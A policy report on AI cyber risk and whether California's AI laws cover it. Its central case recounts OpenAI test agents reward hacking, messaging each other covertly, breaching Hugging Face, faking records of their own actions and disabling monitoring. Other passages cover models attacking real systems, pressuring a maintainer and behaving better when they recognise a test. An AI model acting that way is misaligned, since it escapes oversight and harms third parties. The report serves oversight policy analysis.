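Apart from cases in which models broke into outside systems during tests, people directed most of the documented attacks of 2026. In May, Google described what may be the first case of criminals using AI to find and exploit a "zero-day", a flaw unknown to the software's maker, according to Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that the group planned to attack many targets at once, but that its own errors probably hindered the plan and the flaw was later patched. Google also found state-backed hackers from China, North Korea and Russia using AI, including to research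 software flaws, according to The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit*.

Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It rated 33% of the users as medium risk or higher in the first six months and 56% in the second, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Is Making Cyberattacks More Autonomous And Dangerous* (2026). The least skilled users used almost as many techniques as the most skilled, about 16 compared with 20, which suggests that AI made up for some of their lack of skill. But the study included only users Anthropic caught, so better detection may explain part of the rise in risk ratings.

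Security companies also report steep increases, though they sell protection. CrowdStrike counted 89% more attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" in 2025 than in 2024, but found that AI mostly improved existing methods, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly in the Last Year, Warns CrowdStrike*. The security company Semperis surveyed victims of ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and 84% said attackers had used AI, according to CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*. That figure could include attackers who only used a chatbot to polish an email. Securin (2026), which analyzed attacks on 7,061 victims, found that only a few campaigns depended critically on AI and that people still made the operational decisions.

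### Do attackers or defenders gain first?

People who expect AI to help attackers before it helps defenders point to how long repairs take. Hospitals and power companies often run old software that nobody maintains, or that they can't easily switch off for an update. Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* summarizes the concern that defenders must patch everything while an attacker needs only one success. On this view, developers should test a model's hacking skill before releasing it, and give the model first to the people who repair widely used software. Amodei's June proposal for mandatory testing follows from this view of the threat.

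Others think defenders gain more from wide access. Small companies and volunteers maintain much of the world's software, and a list of fifty partners can't include them all. In June, when a federal order made Anthropic's newest models unavailable, more than a hundred cybersecurity and technology executives wrote that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders," according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026).

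Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more may depend on how much each side spends. Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, quotes the writer Drew Breunig's rule that defenders must spend more on AI to discover exploits than attackers will spend to use them. Defenders have an advantage in shared software, because its users can split the cost of searching for exploits and one fix protects them all. A hospital with a custom-built records system has to pay for the whole search itself.

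Fortinet's data favor the first view. Attackers began to exploit critical flaws within 24 to 48 hours, down from 4.76 days in its earlier reports. This takes away much of the protection that prompt patching used to give. An organization that takes 5 days to install a patch would see its period of exposure grow from about six hours to three or four days. For one that takes 30 days, exposure would grow only from about 25 days to 28 or 29. Fortinet's figures describe 2025, so Mythos Preview cannot have caused the change.

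The main evidence for the second view is that wider access has not yet led to a disaster. GPT-5.5 matched the first version of Mythos Preview on AISI's simulated network, and Epoch AI notes that no cyber catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's launch. But a few months without a catastrophe is weak evidence about the risk of rare events. Epoch AI also concludes that if Mythos-level skills became widely available, software makers and users would have to patch much faster to prevent a large increase in successful attacks.

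In the long run, defenders' best hope may be formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof that a program has some property, such as never making a certain kind of memory error. Such proofs have been extremely laborious. Verifying seL4, an operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. If AI makes them much easier to produce, software makers could protect far more code. Once a proof rules out a kind of error in a program, attackers can't find one there, even with a better AI model. But each proof covers only the specified properties, and it can't stop an employee from giving away a password.

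Both threat models may be right, but for different periods. Just after a jump in capability, attackers can use new flaws faster than slow organizations can fix them. Over several years, well-maintained software should become harder to attack. A few months of staged access is therefore easier to justify than a permanent restriction, provided that the people who get the model early fix the software everyone else depends on.

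### A ransomware campaign under California's law

Ransomware is a good test of SB 53's definition of a catastrophic cyberattack, which requires that the model act without human supervision and that a single incident exceed the harm threshold. In a hypothetical case, a gang uses a frontier model to attack 400 companies over six months. The model writes the malicious code and drafts the demands, but people choose the victims, decide when to lock the victims' files and set the ransom. Each company pays $1 million and loses $2 million in sales while its computers are down, for a total cost of $1.2 billion across all 400.

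Now suppose the gang gives an AI agent one instruction and leaves it alone. The agent breaks into a supplier that all 400 companies use and locks the companies' files in one night, at the same total cost.

| Condition in SB 53 | Campaign directed by people | One attack by an unsupervised agent |
|---|---|---|
| No meaningful human oversight | Probably fails, because people direct each attack | Probably met |
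| Single incident | Probably fails, because there are 400 separate break-ins | Probably met |
| Over $1 billion in property damage or loss | Fails, at $3 million or less per break-in | Met only if lost sales count; the ransoms come to $400 million |

An attack could instead meet the harm threshold by causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, for instance if hospitals lost access to patients' records, but the other two conditions would still apply. The statute does not define "single incident" or "meaningful", so a court might interpret these terms differently. It defines "property" as tangible or intangible property, so it is unclear whether lost sales count.

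The directed campaign looks more like the ransomware that Securin studied. But Chris Inglis, a former national cyber director who sits on Semperis's board, told CBS News that autonomous ransomware attacks are already happening. If criminals let AI make more of their decisions, more of their attacks will fit California's definition.

Tests can help even when an attack falls outside the definition. A developer that checks whether its model can attack a network on its own also learns a good deal about what a criminal could do with it. Incident reporting is less useful for such attacks. The attack that Google voluntarily disclosed in May would not have triggered a report under SB 53, since it caused no catastrophic harm.

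### Did any legal duty shape the Mythos release?

Anthropic voluntarily restricted Mythos Preview, as far as the public record shows. According to its *System Card* (2026), the decision did not stem from the requirements of the company's voluntary safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy. SB 53, the only one of the three state laws then in force, does not set a standard that a model must meet before release.

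The law probably required Anthropic to publish information about Mythos Preview. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines deployment as making a model available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Anthropic's partners were using Mythos Preview to examine their own software, so even this restricted release probably counted as deployment. But Anthropic was already publishing system cards before the law took effect, so it might well have published this one anyway.

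Federal officials then influenced access to AI models without using a frontier AI safety law. In April, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more organizations access to Mythos, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order that called for early government access to the models with the most advanced cyber capabilities. Participation is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Some people involved had pushed to make the testing mandatory, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026).

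Ten days later, the government did use legal force. On June 9, Anthropic had released two versions of the same underlying model: Fable 5, with strong safeguards, to the public, and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners. On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered the company to deny both to all foreign nationals, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports. Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality, so it shut off access for everyone.

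The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could find the same flaws. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often. The government lifted the controls on June 30. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

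This was a rare real-world test of a power to block a release. The government cut off access within hours, and Anthropic strengthened a safeguard in less than three weeks. But defenders also lost access to the models, and the order did little to hinder attackers if Anthropic's comparison with other models is right. Anthropic agreed in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but objected that this order lacked a fair and transparent statutory process. The FRONTIER Act would provide such a process.

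### What the state laws could add

The **covered share** depends on which attacks make up most of the risk. An attacker who needs the best exploit-writing model must get it from one of a few large developers, most of which are bound by the laws. An ordinary ransomware gang can use a weaker model. Criminals already trade models with their safety limits removed, and posts about AI on dark-web forums rose from 38 in December 2025 to nearly 1,500 in February 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *The 'year of AI'* (2026).

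**Detection** is relatively strong for cyberattacks because testers can measure hacking skill without months of laboratory trials. Anthropic saw the jump in Mythos Preview's abilities before it released the model, and AISI confirmed it within about a week. But the best models now succeed almost every time on AISI's longest individual tasks, so the tests are becoming too easy. The law helps most when a developer would otherwise skip the tests or hide the results.

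The chance of **action** is lower. If a less cautious company had built such a model first, SB 53 would have let it publish its risk assessment on the day of release, leaving software makers no time to prepare. The law would have enforced a promise of staged access only if the company had put one in its framework and not withdrawn it.

Any delay has a limited effect, because attackers can wait for another model or use one the laws don't cover. By May, GPT-5.5 had matched the first version of Mythos Preview on AISI's simulated network. But a patch that a hospital installs during the delay keeps working afterward, so even a short delay can permanently remove some risk. For that, defenders need early access to the model, and somebody has to write and install the patches. None of the three state laws requires early access or patching.

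## Would the laws make developers less likely to lose control of their systems?

Loss of control happens when an AI system acts against the intentions of its developer or user and they cannot promptly stop it. It can happen without an attacker. People who worry about this pathway usually describe four steps.

Loss of control starts in training and doesn't require a system to hate people or want freedom. Developers train AI agents partly by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earned a high score. If a coding agent scores well by copying an answer instead of writing the program, training strengthens the copying. Researchers call this reward hacking, and they call a system misaligned if it pursues something other than what its developer wanted. The agent then carries the habit into a setting where it has real access to computers or the internet, and the people and programs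 supervising it either fail to notice or let it continue. The damage depends on how capable the agent is. A weak model that cheats spoils a test, but a model that hacks as well as an expert can break into another company's systems.

Sceptics think that whether developers lose control of their systems depends almost entirely on supervision. They argue that software has always done things its makers did not intend, and that competent companies contain it. On this view, a company that runs a hacking program unmonitored in a poorly secured laboratory is negligent, much like a chemical company that runs a plant with a faulty valve. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, takes this view. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he dismisses "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems run amok" and blames a company culture that put growth ahead of safety.

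Which laws would help depends on why developers lose control of their systems. If the cause is negligence, ordinary liability and security standards might be enough. If it is misalignment, the safeguards have to withstand a system that searches for gaps in them, and each new model is better at finding them.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The best evidence on both accounts comes from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can hack. Each agent received a piece of software with a known flaw and had to use only that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access.

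Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other came from those 198. Stuck agents began looking for ways to cheat. They found an unintended way to leave each other messages, and then a way onto the internet.

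METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, sent three people to OpenAI to study what the agents did. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model. The rest ran without the usual filters on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI also sells.

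Most of these agents could already produce the flag by cheating. Their written reasoning shows that they expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained it, and METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check, so the attack could not have raised any of their scores.

The agents did limited harm. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also changed code in one repository, but the change never reached a released product. Separately, agents gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected, and neither report describes any injury.

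OpenAI had several chances to stop this. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a security alert led responders to the ExploitGym test, and they worked out that agents were using an internal service to communicate. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. A week later the agents' activity knocked that service out, and responders found that somebody or something had taken administrator-level control of it. They repaired the service, and cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7. The attack on Hugging Face's servers began on July 11.

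Hugging Face discovered the intrusion on its own and disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until July 20. OpenAI already had programs that monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but it was not running them on these tests. It estimates that the current version of this monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

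### What the investigators agreed not to examine

METR's report describes the agents in unusual detail but contains little about the company, because METR and OpenAI agreed to that scope. The investigation covered June 26 to July 13, which left out the first warnings in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own cluster. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's investigation and planned repairs. The investigators did not examine how the behavior arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

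OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says the company made no unexplained redactions that mattered to METR's conclusions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits. It also acknowledges that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some judgment calls in the drafting.

Another limitation is that METR gave much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, because the transcripts were far too long for three people to read. METR found no case of these agents lying about the evidence, but it isn't confident that it would have caught one. The agents tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reviewing, and one described a plainly deceptive act in misleadingly mild terms.

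### Misalignment or negligence?

The exclusions matter to the dispute because the investigators closely studied the evidence for misalignment but did not examine most of the evidence on negligence. OpenAI's own account includes some evidence of both kinds.

On misalignment, OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common during a training run that fed into the research model, and that training then reinforced it. The first step of the pathway has therefore been observed in a real system. The agents' reasoning shows that many recognized the attack as outside their task and took part anyway. Of 533 agents active on the message board before the attack, more than 90% joined in. A few refused, and some tried to stop others from moving private data.

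The case for negligence is that OpenAI ran its most persistent hacking model without monitors, overlooked or misjudged several warnings, and restarted the tests after finding a serious compromise. It later found that the instructions and controls it uses for ChatGPT could reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. This strongly supports the sceptics, because it means known precautions would have prevented most of the behavior. However, even a hundredfold reduction does not guarantee safety when a company runs tens of thousands of agents at once.

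The accounts are compatible, because training explains why the agents were trying to get out, while negligence explains why they succeeded and why OpenAI took so long to notice. The sceptics' account becomes harder to defend if similar things happen outside poorly guarded tests. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI disclosed that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Carelessness about monitoring would not by itself cause a program to switch the monitoring off.

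### Why SB 53 did not apply

Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a California Assembly hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. The office later said the law was never meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. Snow's claim can be checked against the four kinds of critical safety incident listed in AGORA's copy of the statute.

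| Kind of incident in SB 53 | Did the Hugging Face attack qualify? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to model weights, or their alteration or theft, resulting in death or bodily injury | No. Nobody was hurt. |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized | No. The agents carried out an unsupervised cyberattack and evaded their developer's control, but the reported harm is nowhere near 50 casualties or $1 billion. |
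| Loss of control causing death or bodily injury | No. OpenAI lost control, but nobody was hurt. |
| Deception that subverts the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable. |

The case for applying the deception clause is stronger than Snow's statement suggests. METR found that about 7% of the agents whose transcripts it reviewed had faked parts of the record of their own actions. These fakes were small trials, and whenever agents explained their interest in tampering, they said they wanted to fool the automated scorer, not a person. OpenAI could therefore argue that the agents were cheating on a test, not subverting its monitoring. But a falsified record also misleads any employee who relies on it later.

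The statute excludes only evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but ExploitGym tests whether a model can break into assigned software. The first unauthorized messages also appeared in May during ordinary training, not during an evaluation.

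The remaining question is whether the episode showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI called it a "warning shot" and wrote that models had reached a level that could allow real loss of control, which makes it awkward to argue that the risk had not risen. Snow also spoke 16 days before METR published its evidence of faked records. But the developer makes the initial judgment in private and has good reasons to read an ambiguous clause narrowly. At the same hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

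### Would SB 1047 have covered it?

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident. He is probably right about the reporting requirement. SB 1047's final text required a developer to notify the attorney general within 72 hours of an "artificial intelligence safety incident", even if nobody was hurt. That term included a model autonomously doing something its user had not requested and a critical failure of technical controls, both of which describe the incident.

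But the event had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. OpenAI could have argued that agents trying to get a high test score were nowhere near causing that. This argument looks weak for July, given how far the agents got into two companies' systems. It would have been stronger on June 27, when responders had seen agents communicating and probing an internal network but had not yet found the administrator-level compromise.

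The report's usefulness would have depended on when it was filed. If the June 27 discovery had counted, the attorney general would have received it by June 30, eleven days before the agents breached Hugging Face. If only the July 5 discovery counted, the deadline would have been July 8, three days before the breach. To prevent the breach, someone in the attorney general's office would still have had to understand the report and persuade OpenAI to stop the tests. A report filed after July 20 could not have prevented anything at Hugging Face.

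SB 1047's other provisions would have helped less than its supporters suggest. Its ban on models that posed an unreasonable risk did not cover models used only for training or reasonable evaluation. The California Assembly analysis describes duties that did apply before training began, including having a written safety protocol and the ability to shut a model down. But OpenAI was able to stop the ExploitGym runs once it decided to, and in June its staff had not seen the need.

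A shutdown requirement might matter more in other cases. Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* describes one in which an agent did not respond to a "kill switch" and OpenAI had to pause training. The bill's annual audits, due to start in 2026, could have caught the missing monitors if an auditor had looked at internal tests before July.

### The attorney general's case

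California could not use SB 53's reporting rule, so it turned to older law. Attorney General Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena around October 1. His office said developers are responsible for preventing cyberattacks by their models during testing as well as after release (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

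On November 16, Bonta sued in San Francisco Superior Court, alleging that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading the public about its safety practices, and that its testing created a public nuisance. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the state argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous, and did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

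The complaint also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that this is more than the company had disclosed publicly. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these are OpenAI's own reports of lost control, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. In one incident described in the complaint, agents obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June, before the Hugging Face attack.

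OpenAI denies obstructing the investigation and says the state has singled it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found. If every laboratory has the problem, OpenAI's culture cannot be the whole cause, but the danger is also more widespread than Bonta's account implies. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

Fines are unlikely to be the main consequence. The state seeks $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so a defendant would owe $200,000 if a court counted each of the 80 episodes once. The court could count differently, and the state also seeks any profits from the alleged misconduct. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) quotes the Stanford law professor Daniel Ho, who sees two gains more important than fines. A judge could order better monitoring and other safeguards, and the exchange of evidence before trial could produce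 a fuller account of what happened. Unless the parties settle first, that account might cover some of the questions METR agreed not to examine.

Other authorities are investigating. Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena in August over what he called a "complete lack of oversight", according to his office's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). CNA's *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* reports that Iowa leads a group of 15 states seeking information from OpenAI and that the Federal Trade Commission is examining the whole industry. Florida has asked a court to stop OpenAI from working on frontier models without third-party oversight. Bonta said in September that his office was examining Anthropic too, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

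These cases support the view that general law can cover loss of control without a special statute. But the lawsuit came four months after the attack and followed a disclosure that the state says SB 53 did not require. If Hugging Face had not noticed the intrusion, the public might have learned of it much later or not at all.

### Models that recognize a test

OpenAI's case is the largest of several. Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September in which its Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged the behavior misaligned because the models discounted evidence that the targets were real, though it found no attempt to hide the behavior.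 Meta has also said that one of its models hacked another company during a test.

In a July test by Britain's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. The institute found no resulting harm. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that when the institute later replayed the scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often and said more often that they were being tested.

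Those two results are hard to separate, which is a problem for any law that relies on evaluations. Suppose a hypothetical model attacks in 10% of the situations it treats as real and never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 80% of tests, its measured attack rate is 2%. If its successor recognizes 95%, the measured rate falls to 0.5%, and the new model looks four times safer even though it behaves the same outside tests.

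The institute's replay suggests that this is not the whole explanation, because telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower its attack rate. Anthropic's incidents even suggest the opposite, since a model that mistakes the real world for a simulation may behave worse there than it otherwise would. A required evaluation is therefore still useful for measuring what a model can do when it tries, but it is less reliable for predicting what the model will choose to do. Regulators need evidence of that from everyday use, where the model has less reason to suspect a test.

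### What the law would have needed before July

OpenAI's timeline suggests three requirements that could have made a difference.

The most direct measure is **monitoring during training and testing**. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The law sets no minimum for monitoring, and because it doesn't define internal use, a company might argue that a test doesn't count. Since the attack, OpenAI has required its reasoning monitors to run on all training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. After the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A law could require every large developer to follow rules like these. Under such a rule, staff on June 27 would have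 needed a reason to let the test continue, rather than a reason to stop it.

Monitoring costs money and slows research, but so does reconstructing events afterward. OpenAI was using about 7,000 specialized processors, at more than $500,000 a day, to search old training and test data for other incidents, according to Infobae's *OpenAI enfrenta una nueva citación judicial por los riesgos cibernéticos* (2026). Two days of that search cost about as much as SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation. By the end of September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity.

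**Security for internal use** would have required separating test systems well enough that one failure could not give them access to the internet. SB 53's cybersecurity provision covers only protecting unreleased weights, not keeping an agent out of other people's computers. OpenAI says it has since built stronger isolation, and it has kept its largest planned training run on hold while it checks its safeguards.

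The third requirement is **outside evaluators with lasting access**, often called embedded evaluators. METR's experience supports this requirement. OpenAI first invited METR's team for two days and showed it about 285 selected transcripts. The team pointed out gaps, returned twice, and eventually received data covering nearly all relevant messages. It then substantially expanded and revised its findings. An evaluator who worked inside the company all year could have asked for the same data in May. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and open the most serious ones to deeper investigation.

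Access alone would not have been enough. OpenAI's employees saw the warning signs in May and June, but the leaders in charge of incident response did not learn how significant the messages were. An embedded evaluator with no right to take concerns to the board or a regulator could have run into the same obstacle. Evaluators also have to stay independent after months of working beside the people they review. METR worried about discouraging future invitations, which shows how voluntary access can lead evaluators to soften a report. A legal right of entry would remove some of that pressure.

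### Can any test show that a model is aligned?

Other critics object that even these requirements are inadequate, because no known test can certify a model as aligned. One reason is that testing cannot rule out rare failures. If a model completes 10,000 independent test tasks without failing, testers can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 1 in 3,300. A company running a million similar tasks a day could therefore see up to about 300 failures daily. Real use also differs from the tests, and a capable model may tell them apart. These critics often conclude that developers should not build much more capable systems until someone solves this problem.

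Supporters of regulation can accept the objection and still defend the laws, because auditors can check the precautions around a model without certifying its aims. They can find out whether monitors were running, how quickly staff answered an alert, and what an agent could reach if it misbehaved. The Hugging Face case supports this reply, because ordinary precautions would probably have stopped the agents even if no one understood why they cheated.

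The reply may not hold for long, however. An OpenAI research report cited in California's complaint found that more capable models are harder to supervise. Precautions that contain a model in 2026 may fail against a later one, particularly if AI does much of the work of building it. Checking precautions therefore reduces the risk from present systems and gives alignment research more time, but that research may not succeed.

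### How the factors look for loss of control

Much of the near-term risk of losing control comes from the large developers that the state laws bind, because they have the strongest unreleased models and give those models extensive access. But some of the risk comes from elsewhere. In the British case, a government institute was running the test, and OpenAI expects other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon.

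Current laws fall furthest short of what is technically possible in detection. OpenAI's monitors could have caught the attack, but the law did not require the company to use them. Under SB 53, developers normally submit confidential summaries of internal risk every three months, while the agents went from their first command on a Hugging Face server to broad control of Hugging Face's systems in under 13 hours. Developers publish the transparency report when they release a model, and OpenAI never meant to release the research model that led the attack.

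Whether anyone acts on a warning depends partly on who receives it. Two weeks before the breach, OpenAI's staff had enough evidence to stop the test but decided not to. Once the attack became public, the company paused training, isolated the model and rewrote its monitoring rules, but SB 53 required none of this. OpenAI has since called for a stronger SB 53. The FRONTIER Act's wider incident reporting and emergency orders would do more than SB 53 to make action on a warning likely.

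Loss-of-control risk should be less likely to move elsewhere than the risk of biological or cyber misuse. If one chatbot refuses to help a terrorist, he can try another, but when a monitor stops an AI agent at OpenAI, that agent does not reappear at a rival company. The risk can still move if the precautions slow careful developers and a less careful one takes the lead, or if companies shift dangerous tests to contractors the law doesn't cover.

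## Do dangerous capabilities stay with the companies the laws cover?

Even if every large developer takes good precautions, another company can build a model with the same abilities, often within months. The state laws bind a handful of large developers, so they reduce risk most while those developers are the only ones with a dangerous capability. Others can gain that capability in four ways. A developer can publish a capable model's weights, a company abroad can build its own model, somebody can train a new model on an existing model's answers, or training can become efficient enough that a model with the same abilities needs fewer than 10^26 operations.

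These routes overlap. The strongest open-weight models of 2026 come from Chinese companies, which train with less compute than their American rivals and may have used American models' answers as part of their training data.

### Open weights and foreign developers

A company that runs its model on its own computers can filter requests, ban users and withdraw the model. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that a company permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights, because anyone can copy them, remove the safeguards and run the model in private.

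The Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, in June 2026. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most openly malicious questions about hacking but none of ten exploit-writing tasks. The model also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than American models did. But open models also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

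Foreign companies can count as developers under SB 53, but the law's heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Z.ai's revenue was $105 million in 2025. It has doubled every year since 2022, and at that rate it would pass the threshold in 2028. A group such as Alibaba easily passes the revenue threshold because the law counts all of the group's revenue, including online shopping, but Alibaba would also need a model above the compute threshold. Even if a company met both thresholds, California's attorney general might struggle to collect a penalty if the company had no assets in the United States.

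### How far behind are the open models?

Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models lag behind the best models, using its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months, or six if the open model had to score higher than the closed model it was catching up with.

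Other methods give longer lags. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, about eight months behind the frontier. The latest measurement of hacking skill (published October 16, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*) puts Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind.

| Measurement in 2026 | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general ability, January to May | Best available each day | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter test |
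| CAISI, general ability, April | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| CAISI, general ability, July | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| UK AISI, hacking, July | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, hacking, October | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The measured gap between open and closed models depends on the tests used. *How far behind are open models* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones. Epoch AI suggests that developers of open models tune them more heavily for public tests. It also notes that closed laboratories do not always release their best models, so open models are probably further behind the best unreleased ones.

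The lag may now be growing. The Tom's Hardware article *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in late November that the lag could reach nine months, because the United States has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips elsewhere in Asia and because American laboratories are guarding their models' outputs more closely.

An average can hide how quickly one dangerous skill spreads. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over UK AISI's simulated company network, in 3 of 10 attempts. In July, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 did it in 1 of 10 attempts, shortly before the company was due to publish the model's weights. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also reports that Kimi K3 never reached the most serious level of exploit, running code of the attacker's choice, in 41 tasks,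 while the best American models reached it in 20 on average. So the ability to attack a small, undefended network spread within four months, but the ability to write the hardest exploits had not.

### Copying a model through its answers

In distillation, a developer collects a strong model's answers to many prompts and trains its own model to give similar ones. This doesn't require stealing the weights, which SB 53's cybersecurity provision protects. The copy may also lack the original's safeguards.

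People disagree about how much of China's progress comes from distillation. Many people believe that much of it does, according to Tom's Hardware, but several of the companies deny this. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is weak on the hardest hacking tasks. According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026), the simplest explanation for Z.ai's results is that the company is very good at its work. American developers also learn from Chinese models. Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for one of its own models, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026).

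American companies can lengthen the lag by detecting bulk queries and hiding their models' reasoning if Chinese progress comes mainly from copying, but these defenses will achieve little if it comes mainly from Chinese skill. A wider lag in 2027 would not show which is the main cause, because Chinese companies lost access to chips at about the same time as American companies strengthened their defenses.

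### How fast does training get cheaper?

Better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. If that compute falls by a factor of r each year, a capability that first needed 10^27 operations will need only 10^26, the state laws' threshold, after 12 × log 10 / log r months. If r is 3, this takes about 25 months.

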